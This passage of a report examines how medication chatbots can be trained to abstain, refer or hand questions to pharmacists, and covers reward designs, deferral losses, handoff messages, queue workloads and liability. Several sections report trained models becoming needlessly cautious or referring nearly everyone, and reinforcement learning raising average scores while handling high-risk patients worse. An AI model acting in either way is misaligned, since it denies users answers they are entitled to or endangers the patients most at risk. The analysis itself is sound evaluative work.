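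This seems to conflict with Yamin and colleagues' finding that stated cost ratios steer capable models in emergency triage. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, since GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely. The choice also differs, because "Go to the emergency department" is common advice in training data, while training may never have rewarded the reply "I don't know." Referring someone to a pharmacist is closer to the triage advice, so stated costs may work better for referrals than they did on the exam. Nobody has tested this, and it would be cheap to check before paying for training.

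Small models can also learn to use stated penalties for errors. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models of 2 to 12 billion parameters a written case and the penalty for each kind of error, and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without showing their working, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they gave. The researchers then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on example answers with the calculation written out. Afterward, three of the models misapplied the penalties in fewer than 2% of cases with the kinds of wording used in training.

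Training with rewards alone was less effective at this. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one maths model with a penalty that varied from prompt to prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separate models each trained with a single penalty. A service that wants different thresholds for different towns may therefore need worked examples or a separate cutoff for each town, although the two experiments used very different tasks.

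### Teaching a model to say what is missing

"I don't know" is more useful if the model also says which fact is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to do both parts, abstaining and naming the gap. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

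| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong explanation | −1 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | +1 |

A second model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. On about 2,900 test questions, the results were:

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained needlessly |
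|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |

The third row is good evidence that training can make a model too cautious. When training did not penalize needless abstention, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Including unanswerable questions in the training data mattered even more. A model trained without them abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in the test.

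Copying these rewards for a medication chatbot would be a mistake. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that can't work out a dose does best by guessing. A safer version would keep the bonus for naming the missing fact but score a wrong dose well below a needless referral. The reinforcement learning also used maths problems with a missing condition, which resemble a dosing question that doesn't give a time but have little bearing on questions about side effects.

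### Learning to defer

None of these rewards depends on how good the human is. C. K. Chow described the classic version of the abstention problem, for pattern-recognition systems, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering is greater than a fixed penalty for rejecting the case. Reinforced Hesitation trains a model towards the same rule. Neither accounts for what happens to the case after the model abstains.

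Learning to defer adds the human's mistakes to the calculation. If the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If it defers, the loss in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) is:

α × (1 if the human is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here β is a fixed penalty for asking the human, and α is the weight on the human's errors. With α = 1, the model should defer when its chance of error exceeds the human's by more than β.

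Suppose, using invented figures, that someone asks whether they can open a capsule, the model has a 12% chance of being wrong, and β, the penalty for deferring, is 0.05. If a pharmacist would be wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss is 0.08 for deferring and 0.12 for answering, so the model should defer. If the pharmacist would be wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss for deferring rises to 0.15, so the model should answer.

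The usual training methods need a loss that changes gradually, but an answer is either right or wrong, so the loss jumps between two values. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a smooth substitute for this loss that leads to the best deferral rule if there is enough data. It requires only samples of the expert's decisions. In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), a system that learned to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate than one that learned only to reject, because it adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of the person or system making the final decision.

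The basic loss counts every error equally, so for medicines a developer would have to weight errors by the harm they could do.

A recent clinical system uses the idea without involving a human. In Kondadadi and Ortega's *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small text classifier called BERT defers to a larger language model, GPT-5-nano. One task was to spot sentences that report a side effect of a drug. The results below use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a system misses cases or raises false alarms:

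| Method | Sentences sent to GPT-5-nano | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 0.765 |
| Random deferral | 7% | 0.903 |
| Learned deferral | 7% | 0.928 |

GPT-5-nano was much worse than BERT overall but missed fewer side effects, so sending it a few well-chosen sentences helped. A simpler rule, deferring whenever BERT's confidence was below 95%, scored 0.921, compared with 0.928 for the learned rule. On 500 sentences, that difference is too small to show that the learned rule was better.

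The second task was to judge from hospital notes whether a treatment had worked. Learned deferral raised F1 from 0.887 to 0.980, and GPT-5-nano alone scored 0.967. Two other language models supplied the answers used for scoring, and the researchers dropped the cases where those two models disagreed, which probably made the test easier for GPT-5-nano.

Kondadadi and Ortega also trained the deferral rule only to predict BERT's errors. They took GPT-5-nano's errors into account later, when they chose the cutoff. A medication service that did the same with pharmacists would send them the questions the chatbot is most likely to get wrong, including some that pharmacists are just as likely to get wrong.

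### The nearest test on medicines

None of these methods has been tested on patients' questions to a pharmacist. In the closest experiment, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), a small medical model handled simulated requests for repeat prescriptions of blood pressure drugs and anti-inflammatory painkillers. It could ask about facts such as worsening kidney function, and then had to approve, change, refuse or escalate the request. Its score depended on how well the action suited the patient's hidden risk, with 0.03 subtracted for each question it asked.

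| Version | Average score, all 60 cases | Average score, 7 high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After worked examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

Training on worked examples taught the model to ask more questions and to handle high-risk patients better. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall score, mainly by making the model ask fewer questions, but it left the model handling high-risk patients worse than before any training. A developer choosing by average score would have released the most dangerous version. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only seven high-risk cases and one training run, but a similar drop appeared in a separate task about chest and abdominal pain.

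Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding the model for how much each question reduced uncertainty. This helped in the chest and abdominal pain task, but had hardly helped with repeat prescriptions by the end of training. The size of the reward needs care. In a task about blood thinner doses, the model asked 1.2 questions with a small reward and 4.1 with a large one, when the ideal was about three.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulated conversations more than halved under-triage across 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, though some failures remained.

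### The data a medication version would need

Training mainly requires a large set of conversations that pharmacists have labelled in the same format as the methotrexate test case. Learning to defer also requires an ordinary pharmacist's decision on each question, made without seeing the panel's answer. Without these decisions, the training would treat pharmacists as never wrong.

Training data needs to oversample serious cases. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the worked examples in the chest and abdominal pain task, the model never chose emergency treatment. Reinforcement learning can't fix that, because it can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. Even when they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, reinforcement learning didn't reliably correct the weakness.

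Matched pairs teach the model which fact matters. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues made theirs by removing a necessary cost and putting an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place, so that a model couldn't spot the gap from the length of the prompt. For painkillers, a pair might be:

- *I took two paracetamol at noon and none before that today. It's 5pm. Can I take two more?*
- *I took two paracetamol with some water and none before that today. It's 5pm. Can I take two more?*

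The answer to the first message is yes under the British limits, provided the user took none the evening before. The right reply to the second is to ask about the time. Before training, the six models detected a missing cost in 11% to 43% of cases when they answered without working through the problem. After training, five of the six got at least 93% right.

The third source is what happened after past referrals. If pharmacists changed nothing in 98 of 100 calls about one kind of question, the chatbot may be able to answer it, provided the other two weren't serious. But the service would also have to send pharmacists a random sample of the conversations the chatbot handled alone, because records of past referrals don't include the conversations it should have referred but didn't.

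### What can go wrong, and how to check

A model may learn to refer everyone, as the medical version with a penalty of 10 almost did. Developers can check for this by measuring how often the model refers questions that pharmacists have labelled as answerable, and by comparing its total penalty with that of a program that refers everybody. The check is worth repeating during training. On logic puzzles, one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models abstained on 97% of the easy problems early in training but only 10% later, so a developer who stopped too soon would have kept a useless model.

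The model may also learn to react to keywords, for example by referring every message that mentions methotrexate. Matched pairs kept out of training will reveal this, but they should include unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar drugs. In their fine-tuning study, Yamin and colleagues found that models trained to give short answers did almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. But when the costs came in a completely new form, such as a bet instead of an insurance premium, 16% to 43% of their decisions were still wrong.

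Drift is harder to notice because it can begin with an improvement. If a new version of the model can answer questions that the old one couldn't, a referral rule trained on the old version's mistakes will keep sending those questions to a pharmacist. It may also miss new mistakes. After each update, the developer should make the new model answer every question in a labelled set, including those it would normally refer, and have pharmacists mark the answers. The threshold may also need resetting, since *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case, which might suit a service whose model is well calibrated on questions about storage but not on those about pregnancy.

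The pharmacists change too, as new staff arrive, and a long queue can delay even a good referral. Researchers have begun to study both changing experts, in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), and overloaded ones, in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). A service can track both problems by having a panel review a sample of its pharmacists' answers every few months and by recording how long users wait. The fixed triggers for overdoses and severe reactions should stay outside the trained model so that a bad training run can't switch them off.

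## Passing the question to the pharmacist

A well-judged handoff can still fail if the pharmacist receives only a name and a phone number, or if nobody opens the message until the next day.

### What the handoff message contains

Take the 70-year-old woman who takes naproxen and has just collected sertraline. A general chatbot can only tell her to phone her pharmacy. If the pharmacy runs the chatbot, the system can send her question to the pharmacist itself, in a message like this:

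| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, in her words | "Can I take my new sertraline with my naproxen?" |
| Reply needed | By 5pm today; she would like a phone call |
| Medicines | Naproxen 500 mg twice a day, for years. Sertraline 50 mg, collected today, none taken yet. The pharmacy record shows nothing else. |
| Facts she gave | No black stools, no vomiting blood, no past ulcer, no aspirin |
| Not known | Whether the prescriber knew about the naproxen; her kidney function |
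| Concern | Both medicines make stomach bleeding more likely, and so does her age. She may need a medicine to protect her stomach or a different painkiller. |
| What the chatbot told her | Take naproxen as usual. Don't start sertraline until the pharmacist calls. Go to an emergency department if your stools turn black or you vomit blood. |

The "not known" row keeps the pharmacist from assuming that the chatbot checked everything. For the same reason, "no aspirin" should appear only if the patient said so. The last row matters if the pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot. A pharmacist who thinks the patient can start the sertraline tonight needs to know that the chatbot just told her not to. Otherwise, the patient may not know which of them to believe.

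A model can make mistakes in a summary, such as turning "I stopped taking aspirin" into "takes aspirin", so the message should link to the full conversation. The stated concern can also narrow the pharmacist's attention. A pharmacist who has just read about bleeding might not consider that sertraline can lower sodium, especially in older people who take a water tablet.

Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, expects pharmacists to check for such mistakes. Its *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026) requires them to review AI output for accuracy, protect confidentiality, and get patients' consent where necessary. The chatbot should therefore ask the woman before it sends her conversation to anyone.

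### What the user hears while waiting

She also needs a message:

> I've sent your question to the pharmacy that filled your prescription, and a pharmacist should call you by 5pm. Don't start the sertraline until you've spoken to them. You can take your naproxen as usual. If nobody has called by 5, phone the number on the label before the pharmacy closes at 7. If your stools turn black or you vomit blood, go to an emergency department without waiting for the call.

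The chatbot shouldn't tell her this until the pharmacy's system confirms that the message arrived, and it has to base the 5pm estimate on the actual queue. It should also keep reading her messages. If she mentions at 4pm that she feels faint, the chatbot has to check for an emergency again and update its message to the pharmacist.

When no pharmacist is on duty, the chatbot has to refer the user instead of handing over the conversation, and its advice depends on whether the user can safely wait. The woman with the sertraline can wait until morning. Someone who has run out of epilepsy tablets and is due a dose at bedtime can't, so the chatbot should name a service that is open. In England that could be NHS 111, which can arrange an emergency supply.

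If the pharmacy is closed, the chatbot still shouldn't give an answer it has already judged unsafe. It can offer advice on what to do until the pharmacy opens, since "don't start the new tablets yet" may be safe even when a final yes or no isn't.

### Whether people act on the advice

There is little direct evidence on how many people contact a pharmacist after a chatbot tells them to. The British trial of chatbots and medical scenarios, which Oxford researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is partly relevant because it tested ordinary people. Only 44% of the chatbot users' choices were right, and they were deciding what to do about an invented illness, so those who chose to see a doctor did not have to take time off work to go.

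The NHS 111 records cover real callers, but they don't give an adherence rate either. Fewer than half of the callers clinicians rated most urgent went to an emergency department within a day, but some of those who didn't may have gone to a family doctor or an urgent treatment centre, as advised.

An example can show how much adherence matters, even without a good figure for it. Of the 1,000 users in the earlier example, 50 needed a pharmacist and the chatbot referred 45 of them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 60% of people make the call after a referral, but a pharmacist who calls them after a handoff reaches 90%.

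| | Users referred or handed off who needed it | Users who speak to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 45 | 27 |
| Referral by a model that misses nobody | 50 | 30 |
| Handoff | 45 | 40 or 41 |

On these figures, switching from referral to handoff would help four times as many people as eliminating every missed referral. A developer who measures only the model's decisions wouldn't see this.

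### How many pharmacist hours it takes

Handoffs shift the work from users to pharmacists. If each call takes six minutes, the 235 referrals in the same example would take a pharmacist 23.5 hours. The next table shows how the hours change if the chatbot still catches 45 of the 50 but refers fewer of the other 950, and if a good handoff message shortens each call to four minutes.

| Over-referral rate | Handoffs per 1,000 users | Hours at 6 minutes | Hours at 4 minutes |
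|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 235 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 140 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 92 or 93 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

If one in ten of PC Chat's 100,000 first-week questions was about medicines, as in the Copilot logs, a 20% over-referral rate would mean about 2,350 handoffs and 235 hours of calls a week. Those calls would occupy nearly seven pharmacists working 35 hours each and doing nothing else. The true figure could be much higher, because people probably ask a pharmacy's chatbot about medicines more often than they ask Copilot.

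Average hours also understate the problem, because questions arrive in bunches. The standard formula for a queue with one person serving it is:

average wait = (arrivals ÷ capacity) ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are per hour. At six minutes a call, one pharmacist can handle 10 an hour:

| Handoffs per hour | Share of the pharmacist's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
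| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |

The formula assumes that questions arrive at random, that call lengths vary a lot, and that the pharmacist takes calls in order. The wait more than doubles when handoffs rise from eight an hour to nine, so a small rise in over-referral can delay everyone. At ten or more an hour, the queue keeps growing.

Pharmacies can shorten the wait by sharing a queue. When two pharmacists each get eight handoffs an hour in separate queues, people wait 24 minutes on average. Sharing one queue of 16 an hour cuts the average to about 11 minutes, because neither pharmacist sits idle while the other has people waiting. A chain with many branches could do this easily, provided the pharmacist who answers can see the patient's record.

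### What to do when the queue is full

When the queue is long, the pharmacist's call may come too late to help. A call at 7pm does little for someone whose dose was due at 6pm. The pharmacist should therefore first call whoever needs an answer soonest, unless someone else faces a more serious danger.

| User's situation | Short queue | Two-hour queue |
|---|---|---|
| Face swelling after a new antibiotic | Emergency service | The same |
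| May have taken too much of a heart medicine | Poison centre | The same |
| Missed three days of warfarin, next dose due in an hour | Handoff | Move to the front; if nobody is free, refer to another open service |
| Wants to start sertraline while taking naproxen | Handoff, call today | Handoff, call tomorrow, and don't start it yet |
| Wants to add an optional herbal remedy | Handoff | Advise against it for now, and offer a call later in the week |

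The first two users never join the queue, even when it is short. For the others, the service can change the order, timing or destination of handoffs before it considers handing off fewer people.

If the queue is still too long, the referral threshold can rise for the less dangerous questions. An unnecessary handoff does more harm in a busy hour because it delays everyone behind it. If a missed referral has a weight of 20, doubling the weight of an unnecessary handoff from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%.

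A pharmacy might raise the handoff threshold to hide a staff shortage. If the threshold rises every afternoon, the queue will look manageable while the chatbot answers more questions that need a pharmacist. The system should record every user who would have reached a pharmacist at the normal threshold, so managers can see how many more pharmacist hours they need to pay for.

### Systems in use and in development

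*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that covers only the emergency contraceptive pill. Finnish customers can buy it without a prescription, but the law requires extra counselling. The researchers split the consultation into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as finding out how long ago the customer had sex and whether an illness or another medicine rules out a pill.

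The project's first version followed a fixed chart and was too rigid for real conversation. In the new version, a written specification lists the steps, and a language model talks with the customer. Each step has a risk level from 1 to 5, a rule for checking that it succeeded, and instructions for what to do if it didn't. A second model matches the customer's words to the system's list of conditions, and a third determines which pills are safe.

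Matching what a customer says to the database can be hard. A customer with coeliac disease won't use the database's term, "severe malabsorption disorder", so a model has to connect the two. Asthma matters for some pills only if the customer takes glucocorticoids (steroids), so the system has to ask. When a starch allergy could match either potato or corn starch, an earlier design sometimes took the first match. The newer design returns both so that the model can ask which starch the customer is allergic to.

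Sabel and colleagues found that the model could skip a step when a conversation departed from the specification. They recommend that a human monitor the system closely at first and less as it proves reliable. The risk levels could also guide handoffs, although the paper doesn't propose this. For example, the model could try again when a step with risk 1 fails its check, but send the customer to a pharmacist when a step with risk 5 fails.

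PC Chat has the opposite design, with many topics and mostly short exchanges. It also shows how a company's interests can affect a referral. According to CP24, PC Chat suggests Shoppers Drug Mart branches and directs users to a competitor if there are none nearby. It is unclear whether it also does this when the nearby Shoppers is closed and a competitor is open. With the user's consent, it could also recommend products sold in the company's grocery stores. Users can chat anonymously, which protects their privacy but rules out a handoff unless they leave a phone number.

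Utah has gone further and let AI systems prescribe. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a pilot with Nolla Health began on 5 October. The AI can issue a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. The state already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines used to treat chronic conditions.

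In the acne pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing. It would be far too high for warfarin, where a similar pilot would need many more patients at each stage. Review after the fact also protects only later patients, unless the physician can reach the affected patient in time.

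### Who answers for an error

Suppose the woman starts sertraline, keeps taking naproxen and has a serious bleed. The chatbot may have told her that the combination was fine, or its message may have reached the pharmacist with no mention of naproxen. The message may have been correct but sat unread until the next day, or the pharmacist may have read it and given bad advice. Responsibility is clearest in the last case, because the pharmacist had the facts and made the decision.

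Pharmacists already have a duty to advise patients. In the United States, a 1990 federal law led states to require pharmacists to offer counselling to people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and most states extended the duty to other patients. In Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) holds pharmacists personally accountable for their practice even when they use AI, and it can investigate one who relied on a tool without using professional judgement. Pharmacy owners there must check that a tool is safe and suitable, assess its risks, train staff and monitor it, and inspectors can ask for evidence.

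The General Pharmaceutical Council regulates pharmacists, but it doesn't regulate the tools or assess their safety, so it has no power over the company whose software wrote the message.

The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), which represents and insures British pharmacists, objects to this gap. *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association* (Bone, 2026) reports an 11 October speech by Mark DasGupta, the PDA's director of professional development, who warned that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while AI regulation is in its infancy. A liability sink is someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

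In guidance published in August, the PDA (2026) accepts that pharmacists remain accountable for a decision even if AI influenced it. But its *Navigating accountability, technology and inclusion in modern pharmacy* (2026) objects to a growing gap between professional responsibility and control of the system.

The workload figures make this complaint more convincing. A pharmacist with nine handoffs an hour has less than seven minutes for each, including the phone call, and can't read every conversation in full. If the model's summary leaves out a medicine, the pharmacist is unlikely to notice unless the pharmacy record lists it. But a pharmacist who calls the patient can ask what other medicines she uses. Asking takes a few seconds, so it would be reasonable to blame a pharmacist who never did.

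### The National Commission and the developers

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on AI in healthcare. National AI Commission minutes record that members considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption. This uncertainty is bad for developers as well as pharmacists, because a pharmacy may not buy a tool if it can't tell who would pay for a mistake.

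The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model that gives manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out which risks each will control, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants patients to have a way to seek redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

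Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks. It was disappointed that the report did not specifically recommend updating product liability law, which governs when a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a faulty product. This omission is serious because, although a contract can divide responsibility between a pharmacy and a developer, a small pharmacy has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

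The main difficulty for regulators is that AI products keep changing after approval. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed solution to British learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients, much as in Utah. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. It sets out first steps, but most of the changes are still to come.

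Developers have a fair argument against approving each version separately. If every update needs a long review, patients keep using an older model that makes more mistakes. The Commission partly agrees. It found that the current rules make timely updates difficult, and it wants manufacturers to be able to get planned changes authorised in advance. Industry groups that welcomed the report asked for predictable rules proportionate to the risk.

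General chatbots are harder to fit into these rules because regulators usually decide whether software is a medical device by its intended purpose, and AI companies describe their assistants as sources of information. American law exempts some software that supports health professionals from device regulation, but not software that advises patients. A company may still avoid regulation by presenting its chatbot as a general information or wellness tool. The Commission recommends a clearer definition of a medical device, and National AI Commission members also discussed how to oversee AI products that people use without a clinician.

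The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* reports that the companies' terms of use cap what they would pay at $100 for OpenAI and Anthropic and $500 for Google, and that the companies say their tools don't give medical advice. Developers can reasonably say that they don't know the patient's full history and can't make anyone follow a referral. This defence is weaker when the user has connected their medical records and the chatbot has told them to take a particular dose.

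The caps may not be enforceable either. British consumer law doesn't let a business limit its liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. The patient would still have to prove that the company was negligent and that the advice caused the harm, which could be difficult if nobody kept a record of the conversation.

A pharmacy that buys a chatbot can settle much of this in the contract. The developer could take responsibility for missed triggers and errors in the handoff message, the pharmacy owner for having enough staff to answer in time, and the pharmacist for the advice given after opening the message. The system would have to record the conversation, the model version, the handoff message, when it arrived, and when the pharmacist opened it. An investigator could use those records to tell whether the message left out the woman's naproxen or the pharmacist overlooked it.
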